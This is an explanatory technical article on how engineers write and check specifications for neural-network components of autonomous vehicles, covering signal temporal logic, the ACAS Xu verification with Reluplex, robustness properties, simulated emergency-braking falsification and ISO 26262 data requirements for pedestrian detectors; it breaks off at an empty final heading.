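# Specifying the behaviour of learned components in autonomous vehicles

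## What a specification is, and what a learned driving component does

An autonomous vehicle carries an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system was built for. Much of that software now consists of learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to check with a proof, a test or a monitor. For ordinary software, engineers often write specifications as conditions on a routine's inputs and outputs. Such conditions are poorly suited to a network that processes street images, because nobody can define the correct output for every image, its errors are measured as rates, and each retraining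 changes the network.

A specification can concern the whole car or one part of it. "While moving, the car keeps more than 5 m from every other object" is a system-level specification. "The detector reports every pedestrian within 40 m" is a component-level specification, because it concerns the detector's inputs and outputs.

### Formal verification and functional properties

Formal verification is the attempt to determine mathematically whether a system meets its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, a run in which Φ fails. If the answer is yes, some tools supply a proof. The paper also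 counts simulation-based searches for violations as formal verification, though a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

A proof that a system S satisfies its specification Φ holds only for the environment model E that it assumes. Suppose S is a program that keeps a gap to the car ahead, and Φ requires that the gap never fall below 5 m. If E contains only lead cars that brake at no more than 6 m/s², S may well satisfy Φ. If E also contains a lead car that hits a wall and stops dead, the same program may violate Φ, with the crash as a counterexample. For a device driver, engineers know exactly how the system and its environment interact, and they can safely let E contain more behaviours than really occur. Seshia and colleagues doubt that either is true for a car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may be unable even to list the variables that E needs, and an E that permits every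 conceivable manoeuvre by other road users produces so many spurious counterexamples that verification is useless in practice.

For a single routine, Φ often takes the form of a functional property, a yes-or-no condition relating inputs to outputs. It has a precondition P, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition Q, which the output must then satisfy:

for all x and y: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

Here x is the input and y the output. For a sorting routine, P requires that x be a finite list of numbers. Q requires that y be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as x, each the same number of times. The second requirement in Q is easy to forget, but without it a routine that always returned an empty list would pass. With both requirements, the property determines whether an output is right for any such list. It doesn't refer to how the routine works, so a programmer can replace one sorting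 method with another and keep the specification.

The form carries over to neural networks, because a feedforward network (one without loops) is also a program that computes a function. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that researchers had stated for neural networks. Several of the input-output conditions restrict P and Q to geometric regions, so that if the inputs lie in one region, the outputs must lie in another. The survey classes these as typically partial specifications, which rule out some wrong outputs without determining the right one. A network trained to sort lists can have the complete sorting specification, but nobody has a complete Q for a pedestrian detector.

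### Traces and signal temporal logic

Most driving requirements concern a stretch of time, so engineers state them over a trace, which is a record of the car's state and surroundings over one run. The monitoring tool in *RTAMT* (2020) treats a trace as a sequence of pairs, each with a time and the signal values at that time. A short trace of the distance to the nearest object could be 12 m at 0 s, 8 m at 1 s and 6 m at 2 s.

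Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for conditions on such signals. Its smallest formulas compare a signal with a threshold, as in "speed is at most 14 m/s". Larger formulas join these with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that range over a window of time. "Always, from 0 to 10 s, the distance is above 5 m" requires the condition to hold at every moment of the window. "Eventually, from 0 to 3 s, the speed is below 1 m/s" requires it to hold at some moment in the window. "The speed stays below 1 m/s until the crossing is clear, within 20 s" requires the crossing to become clear at some moment in the window and the speed to stay below 1 m/s up to then. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing for 25 s, the trace violates this last formula even though the car did nothing wrong, so an engineer who does not want that result has to write the requirement differently. *On the Robustness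 of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) takes "until" as the basic operator of the three and defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ" and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues has a typical driving requirement in this language:

always (the car is moving ⇒ distance to any object > Δ)

Δ is the minimum safe distance. A car standing at the kerb with a pedestrian half a metre away satisfies the formula, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. One trace is enough to show a violation, so the survey calls such a requirement a trace property. Some other requirements, such as that a network gives similar outputs for all similar inputs, can only be checked by comparing pairs of runs.

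Besides a yes-or-no verdict, STL can give a satisfaction margin, which measures how far a trace satisfies or violates a formula. STL researchers call this number robustness. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for adversarial robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change a network's output.

An engineer computes the margin from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. The rules below for thresholds, "not", "and" and "or" follow *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), and those for "always" and "eventually" follow *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020).

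| Formula | A trace satisfies it if | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|
| v ≥ c | the signal v is at least c | v − c |
| not φ | φ fails | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two margins |
| always φ | φ holds at every moment in the window | the smallest margin of φ in the window |
| eventually φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | the largest margin of φ in the window |
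| φ until ψ | ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds up to then | for each moment, the smaller of ψ's margin there and φ's lowest margin up to then; of these, the largest |

For the formula "the distance is always above 5 m" and the trace of 12, 8 and 6 m, subtracting 5 from each reading gives 7, 3 and 1. The margin is the smallest of these, 1 m. If the last reading were 4 m, the margin would be −1 m. A positive margin means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative margin means that it violates the formula, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem. A margin of zero doesn't show whether the trace satisfies the formula. If the lowest reading is 5 m, the margin is zero for both "always at least 5 m" and "always above 5 m", but the trace satisfies only the first.

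The margin also indicates how much the signal can be disturbed without changing the verdict. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes that the computed margin never exceeds, in size, the true amount of disturbance needed to change the verdict. In the example, if every distance reading is off by less than 1 m, the car still stayed at least 5 m away. The computed margin can be far too cautious. For example, "the distance is at least 5 m or at most 5 m" is true of every trace, so no disturbance could make it false, yet at 6 m its computed margin is only 1 m.

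The margin of an "always" formula is the margin at the worst moment. If the minimum gap is 5 m, a car that follows at 6 m for an hour gets the same 1 m margin as a car that comes that close once. "And" takes the smaller of two margins without regard to units. If a formula combines a distance margin of 1 m with a speed margin of 0.5 m/s, the speed determines the result. If speed is measured in km/h, its margin becomes 1.8 and the distance determines the result. The choice of units does not affect whether the formula is satisfied, but an engineer who wants to rank traces by margin has to put the signals on a common scale first.

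The margin is useful largely because it ranks traces. A program searching for a violation can move from a trace with a margin of 3 m to one with a margin of 1 m and continue in that direction, whereas a result of only "satisfied" would give it no guidance. A monitor can also compute the margin while the car drives. *RTAMT* supports this for formulas about the past and for formulas that look a fixed time into the future. With the second kind, the monitor may have to wait for the result. For example, it may take the full 3 s to determine whether the car will come to rest "eventually within 3 s".

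### The learned parts of a driving stack

STL formulas refer to distances, speeds and pedestrians. Whether these appear anywhere inside the driving software depends on how its makers have divided it up. The traditional design has four subsystems that work in sequence, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls a modular pipeline. Perception turns camera and other sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian"), a position and a confidence score. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control converts these into commands for steering, motor and brakes. Neural networks have taken over most of the work in the first three subsystems, starting with perception.

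The modules pass each other quantities with a plain meaning, so an engineer can attach a component-level specification to each interface. According to the survey, however, these interfaces are brittle. A team may tune its perception module to score well on detection measures that are only weakly related to good planning, and a prediction module may produce futures that the planner cannot use.

End-to-end designs respond to this by training one network for the final driving task. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the parts of such a network exchange dense features, long arrays of numbers that preserve more of the scene than a list of boxes and limit the build-up of errors from stage to stage. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the individual numbers, so a condition such as "reports every pedestrian" cannot be stated in terms of them. End-to-end designs vary, though. UniAD and VAD, two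 early examples, still chain perception, prediction and planning inside one model. Hydra-MDP scores a fixed list of trajectories instead of computing a new one each time. An engineer can check every trajectory on such a list in advance, for instance for its sharpest turn, but establishing whether the network picks the right one for the scene is as hard as before.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model, shows that even a design of this sort mixes learned and written parts. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion. It produces a short text giving a driving decision and the reasons for it, then a sequence of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Ordinary code converts these pairs into positions using a fixed equation of motion, in which, for example, the next speed equals the present speed plus 0.1 s times the acceleration.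 This conversion has a functional property as clear as that of the sorting routine, but the learned step that produces the 64 pairs has none as clear.

The text does not always match the motion, so it does not reliably restore the readable interface that end-to-end designs gave up. NVIDIA used a rule-based check of whether the manoeuvre in the text agreed with the braking and steering in the trajectory. On a version with half a billion parameters, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.85 out of 1 after a round of training that rewarded it. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the texts improved but agreement fell to 0.53.

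### Parameters, non-linearity and chance

In 2016 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expressed the difficulty as a question about a module that distinguishes humans from other objects: "What is the specification for such a module?" They added that a deep network trained on millions of data points is hard to model even if one freezes its training, and that many learning algorithms give probabilistic guarantees.

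A parameter is a number inside the network that is set during training. A typical network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. By 2022 the networks in the same researchers' work on emergency braking had up to 60 million parameters. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA tested versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an outside count of about 11.08 billion for the released model, some 185 times the 2022 figure. Of these, 2.28 billion belong to the part that generates the trajectory. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters. The company's developer guide gives 34 billion because it adds 2 billion for the trajectory generator. NVIDIA offers this model partly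 as a teacher from which developers can derive compact models for the vehicle's own computer, so its size is not a fair measure of what runs in a car.

Size alone would matter less if the function were linear, meaning that doubling an input doubled its effect and separate effects added up. To bound a linear function over a range of inputs, it is enough to check the extremes of the range. Networks are non-linear because of the fixed function in each unit. A common choice replaces every negative sum with zero, so the unit is either off or passes its sum on. Fifty such units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, more than a thousand million million, and the network follows a different linear rule within each one. Tools for proving properties of networks have ways to avoid checking every combination, but Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of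 Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, judge that such proofs are generally feasible only for networks of modest size. Trying every input is also impractical, because the number of possible colour images of 448 by 280 pixels, a size that NVIDIA uses as an example, has more than 900,000 digits.

A network whose parameters are frozen is usually a fixed function, so the same image gives the same output every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Talk of probabilities can wrongly suggest that the network itself is stochastic, meaning subject to chance, when the chance comes from outside the network.

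Some of the randomness in a learned component comes from training. Developers choose a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the correct label, and look for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, typically starts from random parameters and adjusts them repeatedly on small random batches of examples. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different functions, which can err on different images. Once training stops, it adds no more randomness until the network is retrained.

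Other networks draw random numbers each time they run. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory generator starts from pure noise and refines it in ten steps, and at each step the network computes a direction in which to move the current values. It learned to do this from mixtures of noise and recorded driving. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) writes the direction to predict as a − ε, where a is the recorded action and ε is the noise. Different noise can yield a different trajectory for the same scene. The model also samples the words it writes. In the example code for its successor, NVIDIA fixes the seed of the random number generator so that a run can be repeated, which turns the model back into a function with the noise as an additional input. A specification then has to state whether its condition must hold for every possible noise or only for a given share of draws.

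The usual accuracy figures are generous because they count only the closest of several trajectories. NVIDIA samples six trajectories per scene and reports the average distance along the path between the recorded path and the closest of the six. For the half-billion-parameter version without route information, this was 0.955 m over six seconds. In another evaluation of a model of that size, which may have covered different clips, the most likely of six trajectories was 2.12 m off. A car drives only one trajectory, so the error of the most likely one is more relevant to its behaviour.

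The remaining source of chance is the world in front of the sensor, which affects every learned component, including those that draw no random numbers. Watson and colleagues model the loop in four parts: a sensor produces a reading, a network uses the reading to estimate the state of the car or aircraft, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the vehicle's dynamics turn the command into a new state. In this model, the network, controller and dynamics are fixed functions. Only the sensor reading is random, because the same position on the same road can produce countless different images, but this makes the whole loop stochastic. One of their cases is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. With the same parameters, it got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A perception network's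 error rate therefore depends on both the network and the images it receives, so an engineer who puts an error rate into a specification has to state which images it refers to.

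## Emergency braking with a camera network: where functional properties fall short

Functional properties do work for some neural networks. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which advises an aircraft to keep its course or turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics, so they trained an array of 45 networks, which needs less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of a prototype of these networks.

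Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

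With such inputs, a functional property can be written in one line. In one such property, P requires the intruder to be distant and much slower than the aircraft itself, and Q requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be below a fixed threshold. The Reluplex tool checks the property by looking for an input that satisfies P and breaks Q. It writes the network as a system of linear equations, with two variables for each unit, one for the sum before the on-off step and one for the value after it. Then it searches with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. At first it allows a unit's two variables to take values that don't fit the on-off step, and it repairs these mismatches one at a time. If the same unit has needed five repairs, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating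 input exists and the property holds.

Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others, so Reluplex examined far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. On eight simpler questions, with four hours for each, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, most of them in under ten seconds.

The main test by Katz and colleagues covered ten properties, some for a single network and some for most of the 45. Six held on every network tested, although one of these proofs took about 50 hours. The threshold property held on 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. The tool also timed out when checking that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

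The remaining two properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. The other failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which disagreed on an input the tool found. The remedy was to retrain the network. The proofs also have a small gap, because the tool calculates with rounded numbers and nobody has shown that rounding can never produce a wrong verdict.

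The method succeeded partly because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning, so "far away" is a bound on one number. The right answers were also already known because, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, the lookup table had specified the system before anyone trained a network for it. They expect the technique to suit some planning software but not perception from cameras or lidar (laser ranging), because they see no way to turn the requirements for perception into constraints that a tool could prove.

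### From five numbers to a camera image

Seshia and colleagues' standard example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera records the road ahead, a network classifies what is in each image, and a controller uses that classification, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle to decide whether to brake. Braking changes the car's position and therefore the next image. In one version, the images measure 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network has 1.8 million inputs instead of five.

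Suppose an engineer wants the property "if the image contains a pedestrian, the network reports one". Q is easy to write, but P has to be a condition on 1.8 million colour values that is true of every image with a pedestrian and of no other image. No value has a meaning of its own, because the same pixel can show a coat, the road or the sky. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Seshia and colleagues consider a formal definition of each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible", a difficulty that would also apply to a detector written by hand.

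Developers instead have labelled data, meaning images for which somebody has recorded the correct output. Each labelled image supplies a functional property requiring the network to output that label when the input is exactly that image. Even a million labelled images specify the correct output only for those exact images, and not for an image of the same street taken a tenth of a second later.

Training does not aim at a yes-or-no condition either, but at a low average loss, to which the 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues adds a second term:

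L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λ · R(w)

Here w stands for the network's parameters, m for the number of training examples and ℓ for the loss on one example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. R is a penalty on complicated parameter settings, and λ is its weight. The average loss can be very low even if the network does badly on a few examples. A property that begins "for all images" cannot distinguish a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten from one that misses one in a million, because both violate it. Developers also have conflicting aims, such as fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and joining yes-or-no conditions with "and" cannot express how much of one to give up for the other. The satisfaction margin of STL, rulebooks and numerical requirements for detectors all partly combine the two styles.

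How serious an error is depends on things outside the image. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the network fails to detect a pedestrian 15 m ahead in its lane, the car will probably hit them. If the car is standing at a red light, the same error may do no harm. The two images can be identical, so no condition on the network's input and output alone can distinguish the harmless error from the dangerous one.

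A proof also applies to only one set of parameters. When developers retrain the ACAS Xu network that disagreed with the table, they have to repeat their proofs about it, and a company may retrain a driving network often. Some learning systems continue to adapt in use, so a check before release does not cover their later behaviour.

### Adversarial robustness and its limits

One kind of property avoids the question of what a pedestrian looks like, because it only compares the network's answers with one another. In the definition that Katz and colleagues use, a network is δ-locally robust at an input x if

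for all x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. If δ is two brightness steps, every pixel in an image may change at once, but none by more than two steps. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, the largest δ that left the network's advice unchanged was between 0.025 and 0.05. At another, the network was still robust at a δ of 0.1. That proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for a δ of 0.01.

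Global robustness covers all pairs of inputs instead of the surroundings of one:

for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ |p₁ − p₂| ≤ ε for every output

Here p₁ and p₂ are the values of an output for the two inputs, and ε is the permitted difference. The condition has to allow some difference because a series of small changes can turn any image into any other, so requiring identical labels after each small change would force the network to give every image the same label. Checking global robustness with Reluplex requires two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

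A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image, with the same scores each time, is perfectly robust in both senses. Less extreme networks can be robustly wrong about particular images. The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues contains a form of local robustness that can prevent this. It defines a set T(x) of outputs that count as failures at x, and requires

for all δ: [μ(δ) < β and δ ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T(x)

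In this formula, δ is the disturbance, μ measures its size, β is the size limit and Δ is the set of permitted disturbances. If T(x) contains every label except the correct one, and a disturbance of zero is permitted, then the network must also classify x itself correctly. This form can be used only for images that somebody has labelled, because T(x) then depends on the correct label.

Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what people see. Bloomfield and colleagues reproduce pictures that are equally far from an original by such a measure but look drastically different from one another. They add that an attacker does not need subtle pixel changes when covering a stop sign is enough. They conclude that local robustness supports no claim in a safety argument for an autonomous vehicle. This seems slightly too harsh, since if a network is robust at a correctly labelled image, faint sensor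 noise around that image cannot change its answer. But local robustness covers only small changes to one image, and it does not distinguish errors that lead to a collision from errors that do not affect braking.

To get away from pixels, Seshia and colleagues proposed semantic robustness. It describes a scene s by quantities such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, the shape of the road and the light. A renderer R, for example a graphics program, turns the scene into an image R(s). The requirement is then

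for all s, s′: s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

where ≈ stands for whatever notion of similarity the engineer has chosen. Moving a parked car by 10 cm can change thousands of pixels sharply and the scene hardly at all, so this definition can cover the change where a pixel-based one does not. A network that never reports a pedestrian still passes. However, working with scenes has a further benefit: whoever sets up a scene knows what is in it. If there is a pedestrian in the lane, the correct label follows, and nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. This only works for images that the renderer can produce.

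### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues respond to these obstacles mainly by specifying the behaviour of the whole car first and leaving the network's own task unspecified at first. For emergency braking, the system-level specification requires a moving car to stay more than Δ from every object. This rule refers to motion and distance, which a simulator computes exactly, rather than to pixels. Checking it shows by how much the car meets or breaks the rule, as well as whether it does. The rule stays the same when developers retrain the network, and a misclassification matters only if it reduces the car's distance from an object. Engineers then derive constraints on the network from this rule.

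*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a method for falsification, the search for a run that violates a specification. The method is compositional because it searches the car's situations and the network's images separately and then combines the results.

On the car's side, they replace the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and simulate the car from many starting speeds and distances. The starts from which the car keeps the rule form a set U⁺. They repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong and obtain a set U⁻. The region of uncertainty is

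U⁺ \ U⁻

that is, the starts that are safe with a perfect classifier and unsafe with an always-wrong one. Elsewhere the network's answer should make no difference, since the car either stays clear or crashes with both. This reasoning assumes that a classifier which is wrong throughout is the worst case for the controller. A controller that reacted badly to an answer flickering between "car" and "no car" could crash outside the region.

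In the first experiment, the car starts at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle. A radar measures distances within 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera network to put it into a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver doesn't, the system brakes automatically. The specification requires the distance to always stay above zero. The network matters only beyond 30 m, so the search can leave out all closer starts.

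To analyse the network, Dreossi and colleagues took a picture of a desert road with one car on it and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, rather than searching through pixel values. Each of the three variables ran from 0 to 1, so every possible picture was a point in a cube. They sampled 1,000 points with a sequence that fills the cube more evenly than random draws. The i-th of m points has the first coordinate i/m, and its other coordinates are the fractional parts of i times fixed irrational numbers. They rendered a picture for each point, ran the network on it and fitted a simple function to the outputs.

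The fitted function is a rough map of where the network fails. Dreossi and colleagues made such maps for two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. On 300 random test pictures, the maps' predictions differed from AlexNet's output in 8.7% of cases and from Inception-v3's in 17.3%, so the full simulation still has to confirm each suspected failure. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suspect that its training data included too few such pictures.

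The last step combines the two sides by running the full simulation with pictures that the network gets wrong, at distances where an error could matter. The results with AlexNet were as follows.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | AlexNet's answer | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | misses the car | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | misses the car | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | sees the car, now at the side | 9.09 |
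| 31 mph | 56 m | misses the car | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | sees the car, now at the side | 12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | misses the car | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | misses the car | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | misses the car | 9.93 |

The negative margins are collisions. Values around −24 suggest that the simulated car continued about 24 m past the obstacle's position, which is possible if the simulator does not model the impact. In two cases, Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle sideways, which changed the network's output and prevented a collision. The last three misses did not cause collisions. It would be hard to predict which misses are dangerous, since the car was safe from 24 mph at 35 m but not from 25 mph at 40 m.

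Inception-v3 made fewer errors on these pictures. Sampling still found one miss surrounded by correct answers, for a car 4.88 m away. That error does not affect braking because the radar covers such distances. From a starting speed of 4 mph or more, the simulated car hits an obstacle that close whatever the network outputs.

In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car on a road with a cow in it. They trained a small network on 800 road images to tell "cow" from "not cow", and it reached 95% accuracy on another 200. Then they varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m, its rotation and the strength of red in the image, without using the two imaginary classifiers. They found a cluster of misclassified images and an isolated one. Most of the misclassified images they ran in the simulator led to a collision with the cow. They could not have located these errors from the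 accuracy figure alone.

### What the derived constraints leave open

In a later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues say the derived constraints guarantee that the car meets its system-level specification, and describe them as a partial specification of the network. In their 2018 survey, they describe the constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, and explicitly not as a specification of the network. The braking experiments support the survey's more modest claim.

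A region of uncertainty is a set of speeds and distances. To turn it into a requirement on the network, an engineer would have to add something like "in all these situations, the network reports the car". If someone proved that and the simulation were accurate, the minimum distance would be guaranteed. But "all these situations" includes every image of every car at those distances, in any weather and on any road, and no one can define that set in terms of pixels. The experiment covered one car on one desert road and varied three quantities, and Dreossi and colleagues set by hand how simulated distance corresponded to position in the picture. They say that a proof of correctness is out of reach for the models they consider, which can include parts whose inner workings are unknown. They describe how searching could be extended to proving, but this needs a method that covers the whole region,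 which they leave to future work.

Each run in the first experiment also pairs a starting condition with a single image. A real camera delivers a stream of images, so the network may miss an obstacle at 45 m but detect it at 40 m. Real cars also combine several cameras, radar and lidar, often with further learned components. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would have to scale up substantially for such systems.

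The minimum-distance rule does not limit false alarms. A network that reports an obstacle in every image would satisfy the rule by making the car brake constantly. Engineers need further system-level requirements, for example that the car does not brake hard on an empty road, and each would lead to a different region in which the network's output matters. Checking the rule on a real road also requires measuring the distance, and the car's own estimate may depend on the network being checked.

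A practical advantage of the approach is that retraining the real network does not change the region of uncertainty, which is computed using only the two imaginary classifiers. Only the search for misclassified images has to be repeated. New brakes, a different controller or a radar with a longer range would change the region.

### What verification tools can handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between tools that prove properties of neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*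 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' speed and how well they scale to harder problems.

Network size remains a limit. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, assuming its 300 units are spread evenly over six layers. The largest networks in the braking work have 60 million, about 4,500 times as many.

The specification would remain difficult even with faster tools. Both rounds of the competition used VNN-LIB, a standard file format for writing properties as conditions on numerical inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu properties and local robustness around a given image fit this format, but "the image contains a pedestrian" does not, because nobody can write it as a condition on pixel values. The minimum-distance rule concerns the network, controller, brakes and road together over several seconds, so proving it requires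 a model of all of them.

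## Pedestrian detectors: requirements from data, partial rules and human performance

A company that builds a pedestrian detector has to write requirements for it, even without a definition of a pedestrian, because the car industry's safety standards start from requirements. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from parts that malfunction. Engineers identify hazards, such as brakes that fail to engage, and give each one a safety goal and a risk level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the later work must be. They use the goals to derive requirements for the system, then its software, then each software unit, and test each level against its own requirements.

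*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how this procedure works when the unit is a trained network. The standard assumes that the requirements describe a component's behaviour completely, and that engineers can check each more detailed version against the one before. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of running someone over. The tracing fails at the next level of detail, where a training algorithm gets a set of examples instead of the detailed description a programmer would get. The set is always incomplete, so nobody can show from it that the component deals with the hazard in every case. A low error on the training set proves little, since training fits the network to those examples. Salay and colleagues add that the human concept of a pedestrian may not reduce to rules at all. If so, learning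 from examples is the right method for the task, and a complete specification is impossible.

They also assessed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for software units. About 40% do not apply to a trained network, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. They recommend that the standard keep requiring a complete specification where a function allows one, but accept partial specifications and requirements on the training data for perception. Because some errors will remain, they also recommend safeguards such as a second, differently trained detector.

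A detector can also miss a pedestrian even when every part works as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know, search for ones they don't, and estimate the remaining risk. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that under such standards each company must decide how to collect the evidence and how much is enough.

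### Partial specifications

For a pedestrian detector, a partial specification can be a condition that every correct report must meet. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.74 m) tall:

for every reported pedestrian: height < 2.74 m

This condition applies to the detector's output, but checking it requires a distance measurement, because a child nearby and a lamp post far away can occupy the same number of pixels. Developers can build the condition into training, check it on the finished network or use it in the car to discard reports that violate it. A limit on pedestrian speed works similarly. If pedestrians in the operational design domain move at less than 15 km/h, a "pedestrian" crossing at 60 km/h is probably an error. Checking speed requires comparing successive images, and researchers have developed special logics for conditions that span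 several images.

Rules like these catch only some false alarms. A detector that reports a cardboard figure of normal height as a person still satisfies them, as does one that never reports anyone. Used as a filter, the height rule would also discard a real person on tall stilts. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) survey this work in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and consider it hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient. They expect monitoring in operation to compensate for some of what such a specification leaves out.

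### Requirements on the data

Since examples replace the detailed description, engineers can write requirements for the examples. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) discusses this approach alongside plain-language requirements, diagrams and formal methods. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) goes further and proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test data, so both have the same gaps, and nobody knows how well either matches the roads where the car will drive.

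Under the proposal, the developer and the customer first agree which conditions the test data must contain and in what proportions. In Kuwajima and colleagues' example, fine days make up 40% of the data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. Each condition then gets its own confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reports each class for each true class. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day. At night it must recognise 85% of each, because vehicles matter more then.

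Borg and colleagues wrote data requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. The images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and from every angle at which the camera can see someone upright. Each label is a box that must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Borg and colleagues adapted many of these requirements from earlier work that asked for "sufficient" coverage, and removed that word to make the requirements more specific.

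A script can check many such requirements before anyone trains a network, but meeting them does not guarantee how the network will behave. Labels made by people also depend on human judgement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. Street images may be easier to label, but people still have to decide, for example, whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian.

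### Tolerating what people tolerate

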